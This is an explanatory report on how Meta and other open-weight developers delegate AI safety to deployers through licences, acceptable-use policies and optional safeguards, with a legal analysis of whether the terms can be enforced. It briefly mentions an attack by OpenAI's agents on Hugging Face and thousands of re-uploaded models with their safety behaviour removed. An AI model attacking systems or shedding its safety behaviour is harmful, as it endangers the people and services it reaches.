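# How open-weight AI developers delegate safety to deployers: licences, acceptable-use policies and optional safeguards

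## Who is responsible for safety once model weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama family made such releases familiar, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI have also published open-weight models. Most of these models are not fully open source, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

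A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. It cannot see who runs the model or for what purpose, and it cannot take the weights back. Meta and others have therefore tried to pass much of the safety work to deployers, the people and organisations that run a model in a product or service, whoever trained it. They do this through legal terms, advice and free software.

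### What a developer publishes

Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to a prompt. Training sets them in stages. During pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, which learns to predict the next word. Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words), according to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The result is a base model, which writes by predicting one word after another and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

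Meta described the safety tuning of Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026, in its model card (the document that accompanies a model on its download page). According to the copy of the card in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta first trained the model on curated examples of correct behaviour. It then used reinforcement learning, with a reward signal that penalised policy breaches and favoured helpful answers to legitimate requests.

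Safety tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A retailer might fine-tune a downloaded model on its old customer emails so that it answers in the house style. Because the retailer holds the weights, it can do this without going through the developer's servers, and it could also change how the model handles harmful requests, intentionally or not.

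### Served models and downloaded models

A developer that sells access through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) keeps the weights on its own machines. It can log customers' prompts and the model's responses, detect fraud, close accounts, add filters, or swap in a corrected model overnight for every customer at once. In early 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all kept their newest models behind APIs, ostensibly to control misuse, as Vice put it.

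When people run downloaded weights, the developer has no traffic to log and no accounts to close. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works for everyone who has a copy. One early licence tried to keep the control that an API gives a developer. In it, BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that made the BLOOM language model, reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model "through electronic means". But a plain file of weights on someone else's disk gives the developer no way to do either.

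Several parties usually stand between a model's developer and the person typing a prompt. In the case of Muse Glimmer, the developer is Meta. Hugging Face, the largest model repository, stores the files and serves them to anyone who requests them. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models, keeps its own copy there, with instructions for running it locally. Other people make derivative models by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the original. Hosting providers run the weights on their own machines and sell access. DeepInfra's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, for example, lists $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A deployer then builds a product on one of these copies, and end users use the product.

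The same person can have several of these roles. Muse Glimmer runs on a Mac or PC with a single graphics card, so a hobbyist who downloads it is both deployer and end user, with no company in between. If a start-up instead rents the model from DeepInfra, the host could in principle monitor the traffic much as an API developer does.

Safety duties tend to pass down to deployers. In the model card, Meta recommends that deployers build additional guardrails around Muse Glimmer and run their own tests. NVIDIA's API documentation for the model also advises deployers to evaluate it for their use and add guardrails, and describes trustworthy AI as "a shared responsibility".

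### The instruments of delegation

A licence grants the right to use, copy and change the weights, and sets the conditions for doing so. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow any use on light conditions, such as keeping notices. Behavioural-use licences add use restrictions, which forbid particular purposes. They also commonly contain a flow-down duty, which requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions.

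An acceptable-use policy (AUP) is a developer's list of forbidden uses for a model. Its force depends on how the developer attaches it to the model. Meta's Llama 2 licence incorporates the policy by reference, so breaching the policy also breaches the licence. Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences referred to it. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and identified an explicit licence for 85.0% and an AUP for 21.2%.

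Responsible-use guides give non-binding advice on testing, filtering and monitoring. Model developers usually point to these guides in the model card. In the card reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b* listing, Meta points to its guide and asks developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before they deploy any application.

A companion safeguard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. The deployer has to install it, pay for the computing it uses and decide what to do when it flags something.

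Finally, the developer can make a safety-tuned version the default download. Deployers who take that version get its refusals without doing anything more, whereas the other four instruments all depend on someone reading, agreeing to or installing something.

### How the package came together

Proposals to put ethical limits in model licences predate Llama. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first to 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that licences could complement legislation by making responsible use legally enforceable and letting developers set limits according to their own view of how people should reuse their systems. McDuff and colleagues write that these licences were meant to help research teams without lawyers, who otherwise had to release their work with no restrictions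 or not release it at all.

BigScience's licence for its large language model BLOOM, dated 19 May 2022, was based on Apache 2.0 with added use restrictions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls it the first OpenRAIL licence designed for models (RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licence). It already delegates responsibility in most of the ways that later licences do. Users must require their own users to respect the restrictions, are accountable for the output they generate, and are "solely responsible" for deciding whether using or redistributing the model is appropriate.

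In August 2022 the same circle published a general version, OpenRAIL-M, for any model. "Open" here means that anyone may use and redistribute the model free of charge, as long as every copy and derivative carries the use restrictions. In its post *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative wrote that enforcement is up to whoever adopts the licence. It acknowledged that restrictions on paper might not be enough to stop some misuse of openly released models, but hoped that the possibility of enforcement would deter people.

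RAIL licences spread quickly. The image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a variant. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories with RAIL licences on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24.0% of repositories that stated a licence. RAIL licences ranked lower by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) puts the RAIL share at 12.1% of models and the open-source share at 61.5%. The two counts may not cover the same set of models, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

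Meta was more cautious at first and tried to choose its users in advance. It announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a noncommercial research licence and granted access case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". About a week later, on Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, CyberScoop reported. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent GitHub copyright takedown requests for pages that carried the link, but these could not remove the copies people already had.

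In June the chair and ranking member of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They asked what Meta had done to assess the risk of releasing LLaMA and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They also noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer poses as someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. This comparison shows less about Meta's competence than the senators implied, because LLaMA was a base model and ChatGPT was a safety-tuned product. It does show that the public gets a model without safety tuning when only a base model becomes available.

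Meta widened access with its next release, Llama 2, which it made free for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023. This time the weights came with most of the safety measures. Meta (2023) published pretrained and conversational versions, had its own staff and outside testers attack the conversational one with adversarial prompts, and added a responsible-use guide and an acceptable-use policy. Microsoft offered the model on Azure alongside its own content filters. Meta did not release a companion safeguard model, Llama Guard, until that December.

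### The arguments for and against delegation

Developers mainly argue that a model's risk depends on where it is used, which they seldom know. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a machine translation system with a high error rate, which is harmless when used for fun but dangerous for medical or legal documents. Testing in advance cannot fully solve this problem. Meta concedes in the Llama 2 card that its tests could not cover every scenario, including uses in languages other than English. The deployer, by contrast, knows the product and its users, and can find out which law applies. The Muse Glimmer card applies this reasoning to systems built on the model that under-18s may use, where the deployer must assess and reduce the risks to them and comply with the law.

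A second argument is that central control also leads to mistakes. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) carried a Reuters account of an example from July 2026, when Hugging Face was fighting off an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. A provider that sees only the prompt may have trouble telling a defender from an attacker, whereas the defender knows its own purpose. This is a single case, reported by a company whose business depends on open models, but the difficulty of telling the two apart is real.

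Meta has also claimed that openness itself improves safety. In 2023 it argued that a whole generation of developers could stress-test its models and fix problems quickly. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, goes further and bases safety on a balance of power. He argues that if everyone has strong AI, defenders will have more computing power than attackers and will therefore prevail. This claim is broader than the one about context and has little to do with a deployer's diligence. Someone could accept that the retailer should test its own chatbot and still doubt that wide distribution favours defenders in a field such as biology, where Zuckerberg himself writes that there are few precedents.

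Critics answer that the duty falls on people the developer cannot supervise. The senators granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few firms from dominating the field. But they objected that a company can update a centralised model when abuse appears, while a released one "will always be available to bad actors". A fraudster who downloads a model is also its deployer, and a usage guide will not make him use it safely. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of versions with the safety behaviour deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face.

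Even well-meaning deployers often lack the information they need to keep a model safe. Chae and colleagues found safety-related fields in 75.2% of their 500 model cards, but much of the content consisted of general warnings that the model might produce harmful output, with no explanation of how the developer had tested it or when its safety behaviour broke down. The cards also rarely disclosed which other models had shaped a model's training, so a deployer may not know where the model's refusals, or the gaps in them, came from.

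Developers also benefit from publishing weights. Openness brings Meta users and outside improvements, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. The licence terms leave the risk with whoever runs the model. Özcan and colleagues add that the decision to publish, the last point at which anyone can hold a model back, rests on the developer's judgement alone, with no shared standard. That seems unlikely to change soon in the United States. Two sources told Reuters that the Trump administration had informed developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

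Supporters and critics of delegating safety to deployers mostly have different deployers in mind. Supporters think of a hospital or a bank, which knows its setting and has a reputation to lose, while critics think of someone who wants the model for fraud and won't do the safety work. Both say less about the deployer who means no harm but downloads the most popular version and never opens the safety guide. How well that person's users are protected depends largely on the model's defaults and on whether a host further up the supply chain is paying attention.

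## What do the Llama licence and acceptable use policy require?

Llama's terms come in two documents. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) took effect on 5 April 2025. Its seven sections deal mostly with copying, branding and liability, and only one sentence concerns what people do with the model. It requires them to obey the law and follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which it makes part of the licence. This matters because Chae and colleagues doubt that a policy binds anyone unless a licence incorporates it, though incorporation doesn't settle whether courts would enforce the combined terms. These are the most recent Llama terms. Meta licenses its 2026 Muse models separately.

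### Accepting the licence

People accept the licence by clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part of the model, its code or its documentation. Someone who copies the weights from someone else formally accepts the same terms as someone who registers with Meta, but Meta learns only about the people who register. The Hugging Face form for *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* requires a full legal name, date of birth and organisation. An employee who accepts on an employer's behalf must have the authority to do so.

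Section 1(a) of the Llama licence gives licensees a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the model. Under Section 5(b), licensees own the changes they make. The licence is non-transferable, so a company cannot pass its licence to a customer along with the weights. The customer seems to enter a separate agreement with Meta by using the weights, although no clause states this explicitly.

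### Passing the model on

Anyone who distributes Llama 4, a derivative model, or a product or service that contains either must provide a copy of the licence. This flow-down duty is lighter than BigScience's, under which users must require their own users to respect the restrictions. The Llama licence links to the acceptable-use policy but does not include its text, so a recipient who reads only the licence won't learn which uses Meta forbids. The policy refers readers to a web page for its "most recent copy". Neither text makes clear whether a later change to that page would bind people who had already accepted the licence.

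The distributor must also give the words "Built with Llama" a prominent place, which can be in the product's interface or its documentation, on a website about it, in a blog post or on an about page. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a mention in the first few sentences of an about page is enough, but a footnote or a line on the last page of a four-page article is not.

Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train, fine-tune or improve an AI model, and then distributes that model, must give it a name that begins with "Llama". Meta gives the example of a developer that uses Llama 3.1 405B to write synthetic training data for its own model. The new model contains no part of Llama, so it doesn't need a "Built with Llama" badge, but the model's name must still begin with "Llama". The naming rule doesn't apply if the developer doesn't distribute the model.

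The naming rule is probably marketing, but it could also help with safety. If a model card omits a model's ancestry, a name that starts with "Llama" still gives downloaders a clue to it.

Finally, distributors must keep a text file called "Notice" with every copy of the model, with one line attributing the model to Meta. All four duties fall on whoever passes the model on. They take little effort and don't require finding out who the recipient is or what they plan to do.

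### The 700-million-user threshold

Section 2 is a commercial term that applies regardless of how a company uses the model. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release of Llama 4, the company must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. Meta counts the users of all the company's products, including customers of its software and hardware.

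The 700-million-user test applies only to March 2025, the month before the release date Meta gives for Llama 4, 5 April 2025. A start-up that reaches 700 million users in 2027 can keep using Llama 4 without asking Meta for permission. The requirement therefore affects only a few companies that were already very large, most of them potential rivals of Meta.

### Who carries the risk

Under Section 3, Meta provides the model "as is", with no warranties unless the law requires them. Licensees are "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the model, and they assume the risks of using it and its output.

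Section 4 limits what a licensee could recover from Meta. It rules out lost profits and indirect, consequential or punitive damages, even for negligence. It does not mention ordinary direct damages, so it does not fully protect Meta. However, because the licence gives no warranty, a licensee has little to base a claim on.

The heaviest term for a deployer is the last sentence of Section 5(c), which requires the licensee to "indemnify and hold harmless" Meta against any third-party claim that arises from, or relates to, the licensee's use or distribution of Llama. If someone sues Meta over a deployer's chatbot, the deployer has to cover Meta's losses. The clause has no cap and applies whether or not the deployer was at fault. Meta gives no indemnity in return.

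Under the same subsection, a licensee's rights end on the day it files a claim, against Meta or anyone else, that Llama or its outputs infringe its intellectual property. A publisher that used Llama 4 in its newsroom would lose its licence if it sued over the use of its books as training data.

Section 6 allows Meta to terminate the licence for a breach of any term, including the badge and naming rules. The licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta does not have to give notice or a chance to fix the breach. Sections 3, 4 and 7 survive termination, but Section 5, which contains the indemnity, is not listed, so it is unclear whether the indemnity outlasts the licence. Under Section 7, California law governs the agreement and California courts have exclusive jurisdiction, so a dispute between Meta and an Indian start-up would have to be heard there, whichever side sued.

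As with Llama 2, the licence does not require deployers to test the model or add safeguards. Meta only recommends these steps in the model card, but a deployer that skips them still has to pay if things go wrong. Meta thus relies on fear of liability to make deployers act, which should work better on a bank than on a hobbyist with no assets to lose.

### What the acceptable-use policy forbids

Licensees agree not to use Llama 4, "or allow others to use" it, for the purposes the policy lists. The quoted phrase makes a deployer partly responsible for its users' conduct, but the policy does not specify how closely it must monitor them.

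The policy lists five kinds of prohibited conduct: breaking the law or violating others' rights, activities that risk death or bodily harm, intentional deception, failing to disclose known dangers, and interacting with third-party tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes. These categories do not separate crimes from lawful conduct that Meta forbids. The table separates the two only roughly, because laws differ between countries.

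| Heading in the policy | Already illegal in most countries | Often lawful, but Meta forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law or violating others' rights | Terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking, unlawful discrimination in jobs or housing, unlicensed medical or legal practice | Bullying that falls short of an offence; writing malware to test one's own defences; removing the model's safety measures |
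| Risk of death or bodily harm | Illegal weapons and drugs, chemical and biological weapons | Military and nuclear-industry work, legal guns, controlled medicines, operating power grids, transport technology or heavy machinery |
| Intentional deception | Fraud, some impersonation and fake reviews; defamation (often a civil wrong) | Much disinformation; passing off output as human-written; some spam |
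| Failing to disclose known dangers | Cases where consumer or safety law requires a warning | Cases where no law does |
| Harmful third-party tools | Using a tool to commit a crime | Connecting Llama to a tool designed for harmful but legal conduct |

For conduct that is already illegal, the policy mostly gives Meta an extra remedy. A fraudster already risks prosecution, and Meta can also terminate their licence. When the policy bans lawful conduct, only the contract prohibits it, so the ban's effect depends on whether people accept the contract and whether Meta acts on breaches.

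Meta reads some of these bans strictly. In one of its examples, the policy prohibits an electric company from using Llama to help manage the grid in the city of Burlington. The ban falls under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", but in Meta's example it applies even if the company has tested the system and found no such risk. Government certification as an operator of critical infrastructure does not exempt a company either, although an operator can still use Llama for work unrelated to running the infrastructure. Researchers, government agencies and others can ask Meta for an exception, which it considers case by case.

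This ban is hard to reconcile with the main argument for delegation, that the deployer knows the setting best. An engineer at a power company knows far more than Meta about which tasks on the grid could hurt someone, but the policy overrides her judgement. But Meta warns in the model card that Llama 4 may produce inaccurate responses and that nobody can predict its outputs. If a developer cannot check how carefully each deployer works, a flat ban on the riskiest settings makes some sense.

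The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, objected to this kind of ban from the start. Its post *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that nobody can know beforehand what a technology will be good for, and that the Linux kernel reached medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its licence did not limit the field of use. It points to controlled substances and critical infrastructure as areas where Meta's policy could block beneficial work. A later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, makes the same complaint about the Llama 3 series, whose users still lacked the freedom to use the model for any purpose. Meta has called Llama open source in its announcements, but its FAQ describes the terms as "a bespoke commercial license".

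Meta's own explanations leave some of the prohibitions vague. Meta defines disinformation to include inaccurate information that misleads people unintentionally, but the policy lists disinformation under a heading that covers only intentional deception. The ban on removing safety measures is also unclear, because the licence allows people to modify the model and Meta writes that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Meta even suggests a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model) that reduces unnecessary refusals. A clinic that fine-tunes Llama to speak more frankly about sexual health is probably tailoring safety, while someone who trains it to answer every request is clearly removing a safety measure. The policy's only basis for distinguishing the two is the word "intentionally".

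### Disclosure, reporting and the EU limit

The duty to disclose known dangers is the only part of the policy that requires deployers to give end users safety information. It covers the deployer's whole AI system, including dangers that come from a connected database or tool. But it extends only to dangers the deployer knows about, and a deployer that never tests its product will know of fewer. The model card partly closes this gap, because a deployer that has read it can hardly claim not to know that Llama 4 can give inaccurate or objectionable answers.

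The policy lists four ways to report problems: a GitHub page for faults in the model, a form for risky output, a page for bugs and security concerns, and an email address for breaches of the policy or unlicensed use. Meta asks for these reports but does not require them, even though it confirms that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless someone sends or publishes them.

The policy ends with a limit that depends on where licensees are based rather than what they do. For any multimodal Llama 4 model, meaning one that handles images as well as text, Meta withholds the rights in Section 1(a) of the licence from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta calls the Llama 4 models "natively multimodal", so the limit covers the whole release. A German company that read only the licence would see a "worldwide"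 grant and might not realise that Meta had granted it no rights.

End users are exempt if the model comes inside a product or service. Meta works through several other cases:

- A company outside the EU can sell a Llama-based product to EU customers.
- It can also have developers in its own EU office work on the model, but an EU-based affiliate may not take part in development or distribution.
- An EU resident who works for a non-EU company can use the model for that job, but not for personal projects.

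### What changed between Llama 2 and Llama 4

Each release has its own licence, and the dates below are the ones Meta printed on them.

| Version | Date | Changes to the licence | Changes to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Starting point: copy of the licence, notice file, user threshold, ban on improving other language models | Starting point: first four kinds of prohibited conduct |
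| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Adds the badge and the naming rule | None of substance |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Drops the ban on improving other models; narrows the badge rule | None of substance |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | None of substance | Adds the bans on removing safety measures and on harmful third-party tools, two weapons statutes and the EU limit |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | None of substance | Keeps the EU limit |
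| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | None of substance | None of substance since Llama 3.2 |

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) forbade licensees to use the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. The ban protected Meta against competitors but did little for public safety. Meta (2024) kept it in the Llama 3 licence, which also introduced the badge and the naming rule.

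Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (23 July 2024) lifted the ban by announcing that developers could now use Llama's outputs to improve other models. kemitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* compared the two licences line by line and found that Meta had deleted the whole subsection. The comparison also shows a smaller change to the badge rule, which covered any product or service that "uses" the model under Llama 3 but one that "contains" it under Llama 3.1. This might exempt an app that only calls a model on someone else's server, although Meta still applies the rule to anything "built on" Llama.

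The policy changed later than the licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* contain nearly the same prohibitions. The additions first appeared in the *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, and Llama 4's policy repeats them. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) match the Llama 4 licence almost word for word.

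Meta did not extend these changes to earlier releases, and it still describes the ban on training other models as part of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences. Removing the refusals from Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 breaches the policy, but no clause specifically prohibits doing so to Llama 3.1. Anyone who builds on a Llama model therefore has to check which version it is based on.

### An example: a tutoring company

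Suppose a small Canadian company fine-tunes Llama 4 Scout on maths lessons. It publishes the resulting weights on Hugging Face and also runs a tutoring app for school pupils on its own servers.

When the company publishes the weights, it must include a copy of the licence and the notice file, and display "Built with Llama". The model's name must start with "Llama", as in "Llama-Maths-Tutor", so "Maths-Tutor-Llama" would break the rule. Section 5(a) lets the company use the Llama trademark to meet this naming rule, but doesn't clearly permit it to call the app "Llama Tutor".

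The app also needs the badge, but it is less clear whether it needs a copy of the licence. The licence requires a copy "with any such Llama Materials", and pupils who use an app on a server receive only text, not the model. Meta nevertheless expects any product built on Llama to come with a copy of the licence or a link to it, so the company behind the app would be wise to include one.

The policy applies to both the weights and the app. The company must not intentionally remove Llama's safety measures while fine-tuning. It must apply any age checks the law requires and have a legal right to process pupils' personal information. It must also warn pupils about known dangers, such as the tutor sometimes getting the maths wrong. If a parent sues Meta over something the tutor told a child, the company has to cover Meta's losses. This indemnity also covers claims related to "distribution", so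 Meta could try to make the company cover a claim arising from somebody else's use of the published weights.

Anyone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face also becomes a licensee, bound by the same acceptable use policy and indemnity, and her licence can be terminated in the same way. If she fine-tunes the model again and publishes the result, she must include a copy of the licence and the notice file, display the "Built with Llama" badge and put "Llama" in the model's name. The 700-million-user threshold applies to her too, still based on user numbers for March 2025. If she lives in Germany, she gets no rights to the model itself, although pupils there can use the app. The Canadian company has no express duty to check any of this before she downloads the weights.

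The pupil's position is the oddest. Section 1(b)(ii) exempts anyone who receives Llama as part of an "integrated end user product" from Section 2, the user threshold, so a giant company's staff can use a Llama-based product without asking Meta first. Read literally, the rest of the licence still applies to anyone who receives the model this way, including the acceptable-use policy, the indemnity and the jurisdiction of the California courts. If the tutoring company put a small version of the model on the phone itself, this clause would clearly cover the pupil.

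When the tutoring app runs on a server, the pupil never receives the model, so it is doubtful that the licence applies to her. The acceptable use policy is broader and covers anyone who will "access or use" Llama 4. It bans presenting the model's output as human-written, which a pupil does if she hands in the tutor's answers as her own homework. However, the licence defines a licensee as someone old enough to give legal consent, and many pupils are not. For a 13-year-old, the duty probably falls on the company, which agreed not to "allow others" to misuse the model.

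Meta does not require the company to repeat the forbidden uses in its own terms of service. If the company leaves them out, a pupil who wanted to know the rules would have to follow a link from the app to the licence, then another to the policy.

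## Could a developer enforce these terms in court?

The Llama licence lets Meta end a licensee's rights, order it to delete the model and make it cover claims that third parties bring against Meta. If the licensee refuses, Meta has to go to court, and Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that it would win. They knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over terms like these. They think the reason is a weak case rather than cost, since the companies concerned are among the largest in the world.

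Their argument covers US law, which applies to the Llama licence because Meta chose California law. It is a prediction, since nobody had yet brought such a case. Suppose an electric company downloads Llama 4 from Meta and uses it to help run a city's power grid, which the acceptable-use policy forbids, and Meta sues.

### Does anyone own the weights?

Meta would want to sue for copyright infringement. Copyright law forbids copying a protected work without the owner's permission, so an owner can grant permission on terms and sue anyone who copies outside them. But this works only if copyright protects the weights, which requires them to have a human author.

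In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said that material made with AI qualifies for copyright only if a human had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" the elements that make it a work of authorship. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law fails this test, because the software chooses the rhymes and the words. The Office compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist.

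Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. A developer chooses the training data and methods, but the training process sets the weights themselves. Even a team that wants a model to express a political viewpoint has to work indirectly, by collecting text reflecting it and training until the model's answers lean that way. Henderson and Lemley consider this at least as remote from authorship as writing a prompt. Researchers can edit some narrow behaviours directly, but most of what a model does comes from automated training.

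They add a second argument against copyright in weights, which would apply even if a court found that the weights had a human author. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and courts have repeatedly refused to protect purely functional parts of software. Weights are a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Copyright does protect ordinary software, including compiled code, which no person typed. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1983, in a case that Apple brought. Weights could be seen as similar, since someone who downloads Llama also copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled code translates a text that programmers wrote, whereas weights don't translate anything that anyone wrote. This is persuasive about the individual numbers, but a court might look at the developer's work more broadly. For example, the safety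 tuning that Meta gave Muse Glimmer involved more deliberate shaping than a one-line prompt. The Copyright Office's guidance also dealt with AI output, so a judge could decide that it doesn't extend to weights.

Developers could try to claim copyright in something closely related to the weights instead. They might claim the training data as a compilation, but they collect most of it automatically from the web, and US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged it creatively. They might argue that the model contains copies of their own writing, which it memorised in training. That argument would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models store copies of their work. The code that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright, but users can load the same weights with other software.

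The problem may also exist outside the United States, since Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about weights under Canadian and EU law.

### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found that Meta does own a copyright in Llama, Meta could not use it to enforce every line of the licence, because US courts distinguish between conditions and covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so anyone who copies the work without meeting the condition infringes the copyright. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission. Someone who breaks it may still copy the work, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

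Open-source software relies on this distinction because its users pay nothing and rarely negotiate. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the terms of an open-source licence were enforceable copyright conditions, so a company that takes free code and ignores such terms can face an infringement suit. But a term counts as a condition only if it is tied directly to the copyright permission. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, looked for a connection between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying.

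This test would probably give different results for different Llama terms. The duty to include the licence and the notice file arises when someone distributes copies, and copyright gives an owner control over distribution. The ban on using Llama to run a power grid applies to a company that already has its copy, and seems unrelated to copying. Meta could therefore own the copyright and still have only a contract claim against a company that broke the ban.

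If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, *Jacobsen* does not help developers, because users don't need the permission that a developer would threaten to withdraw. Henderson and Lemley regret that this would weaken genuine open-source licences for models as well as Meta's.

### Who has agreed to the terms?

A developer doesn't need to own anything to make a contract, but the other side has to agree to it. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit distinguished three kinds of online agreement:

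- Under a "browsewrap", a website posts terms somewhere and claims that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Courts do not enforce these.
- A "clickwrap" requires users to click to show that they agree, and courts do enforce it.
- With a "sign-in wrap", a notice near the button tells users that continuing means accepting the terms. The court placed these somewhere in the middle.

Clicking to accept terms forms a contract even if the user never reads them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found terms attached to all 86 AI tools it studied. It notes that US courts treat such terms as contracts, and cites earlier research in which only 0.2% of a large sample of internet users opened the terms. The official Llama download uses a clickwrap agreement, so the electric company almost certainly has a contract with Meta. Henderson and Lemley agree that the requirements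 for forming a contract are low and that any developer could meet them.

The terms may be harder to enforce against someone who didn't get the weights from the official page. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms altered or missing. They also found that one of Stability AI's own pages on Hugging Face let visitors use the company's image generator without seeing any terms. Suppose an engineer downloads a copy of Llama from which somebody has removed the licence, so she never sees the terms or clicks to accept them. Meta's licence treats use of the model as acceptance, but most courts require reasonable notice of the terms first.

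In a related case in January 2024, a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a company that collects web data, had broken the Facebook and Instagram terms. Bright Data could reach public posts without logging in, so it didn't need an account that would have bound it to the terms.

Copyright would avoid this problem, because it applies to everyone, while a contract applies only to the people who made it. Anyone who distributes Llama must include a copy of the licence, so Meta could pursue whoever removed it, but the engineer could keep using the weights. Courts have sometimes enforced terms that travel with a particular object or piece of software and are shown to each new user. A licence file in the same folder as the weights comes closer to this than a chatbot's answers do, though Henderson and Lemley doubt that terms can attach to something nobody owns. A developer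 that publishes weights under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate usage policy has an even weaker claim, because the licence already allows any use.

### When federal law overrides the contract

Although the electric company agreed to the terms, its lawyers could argue that federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, the contract. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. The reasoning is that Congress deliberately left facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use. If state courts enforced private terms against copying them, companies could recreate the rights that Congress withheld.

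One form of preemption comes from the Copyright Act itself, which overrides state-law rights that are "equivalent" to a copyright owner's. A claim survives if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and courts disagree about whether a contract provides that element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, so contract claims nearly always survive there.

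The Second Circuit took the other side in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which only copyright law governs. An AI developer without a copyright in its weights would be in a similar position. Henderson and Lemley group the Sixth Circuit with the Second and think the Ninth may be moving the same way.

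The other form, conflict preemption, applies when enforcing state law would obstruct Congress's aims. Judge Alsup, of the federal trial court in northern California, relied on it in 2024 to reject claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data. X was using its terms to stop other companies copying its users' posts, which it did not own. Alsup found that this would create a private copyright system, remove the public's right of fair use and restrict material that Congress had left free. He distinguished X's terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of users, from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. A click-to-accept model licence looks more like X's terms.

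For AI models, Henderson and Lemley expect enforceability to depend on the term. The examples in the table come from Meta's licences and policies.

| Kind of term | Example | Risk that copyright law displaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training competing models | Llama 2's ban on improving other language models | High, because it controls the reuse of material the developer probably doesn't own |
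| Rules for copies and derivative models | Llama 4's naming rule | High in courts that follow the Second Circuit |
| Noncommercial use only | The first LLaMA's research licence | Low in courts that follow *ProCD*, higher in the Second Circuit and under Alsup's reasoning |
| Use restriction | The bans on impersonation and malware | Lower, because the term concerns deception or public safety |

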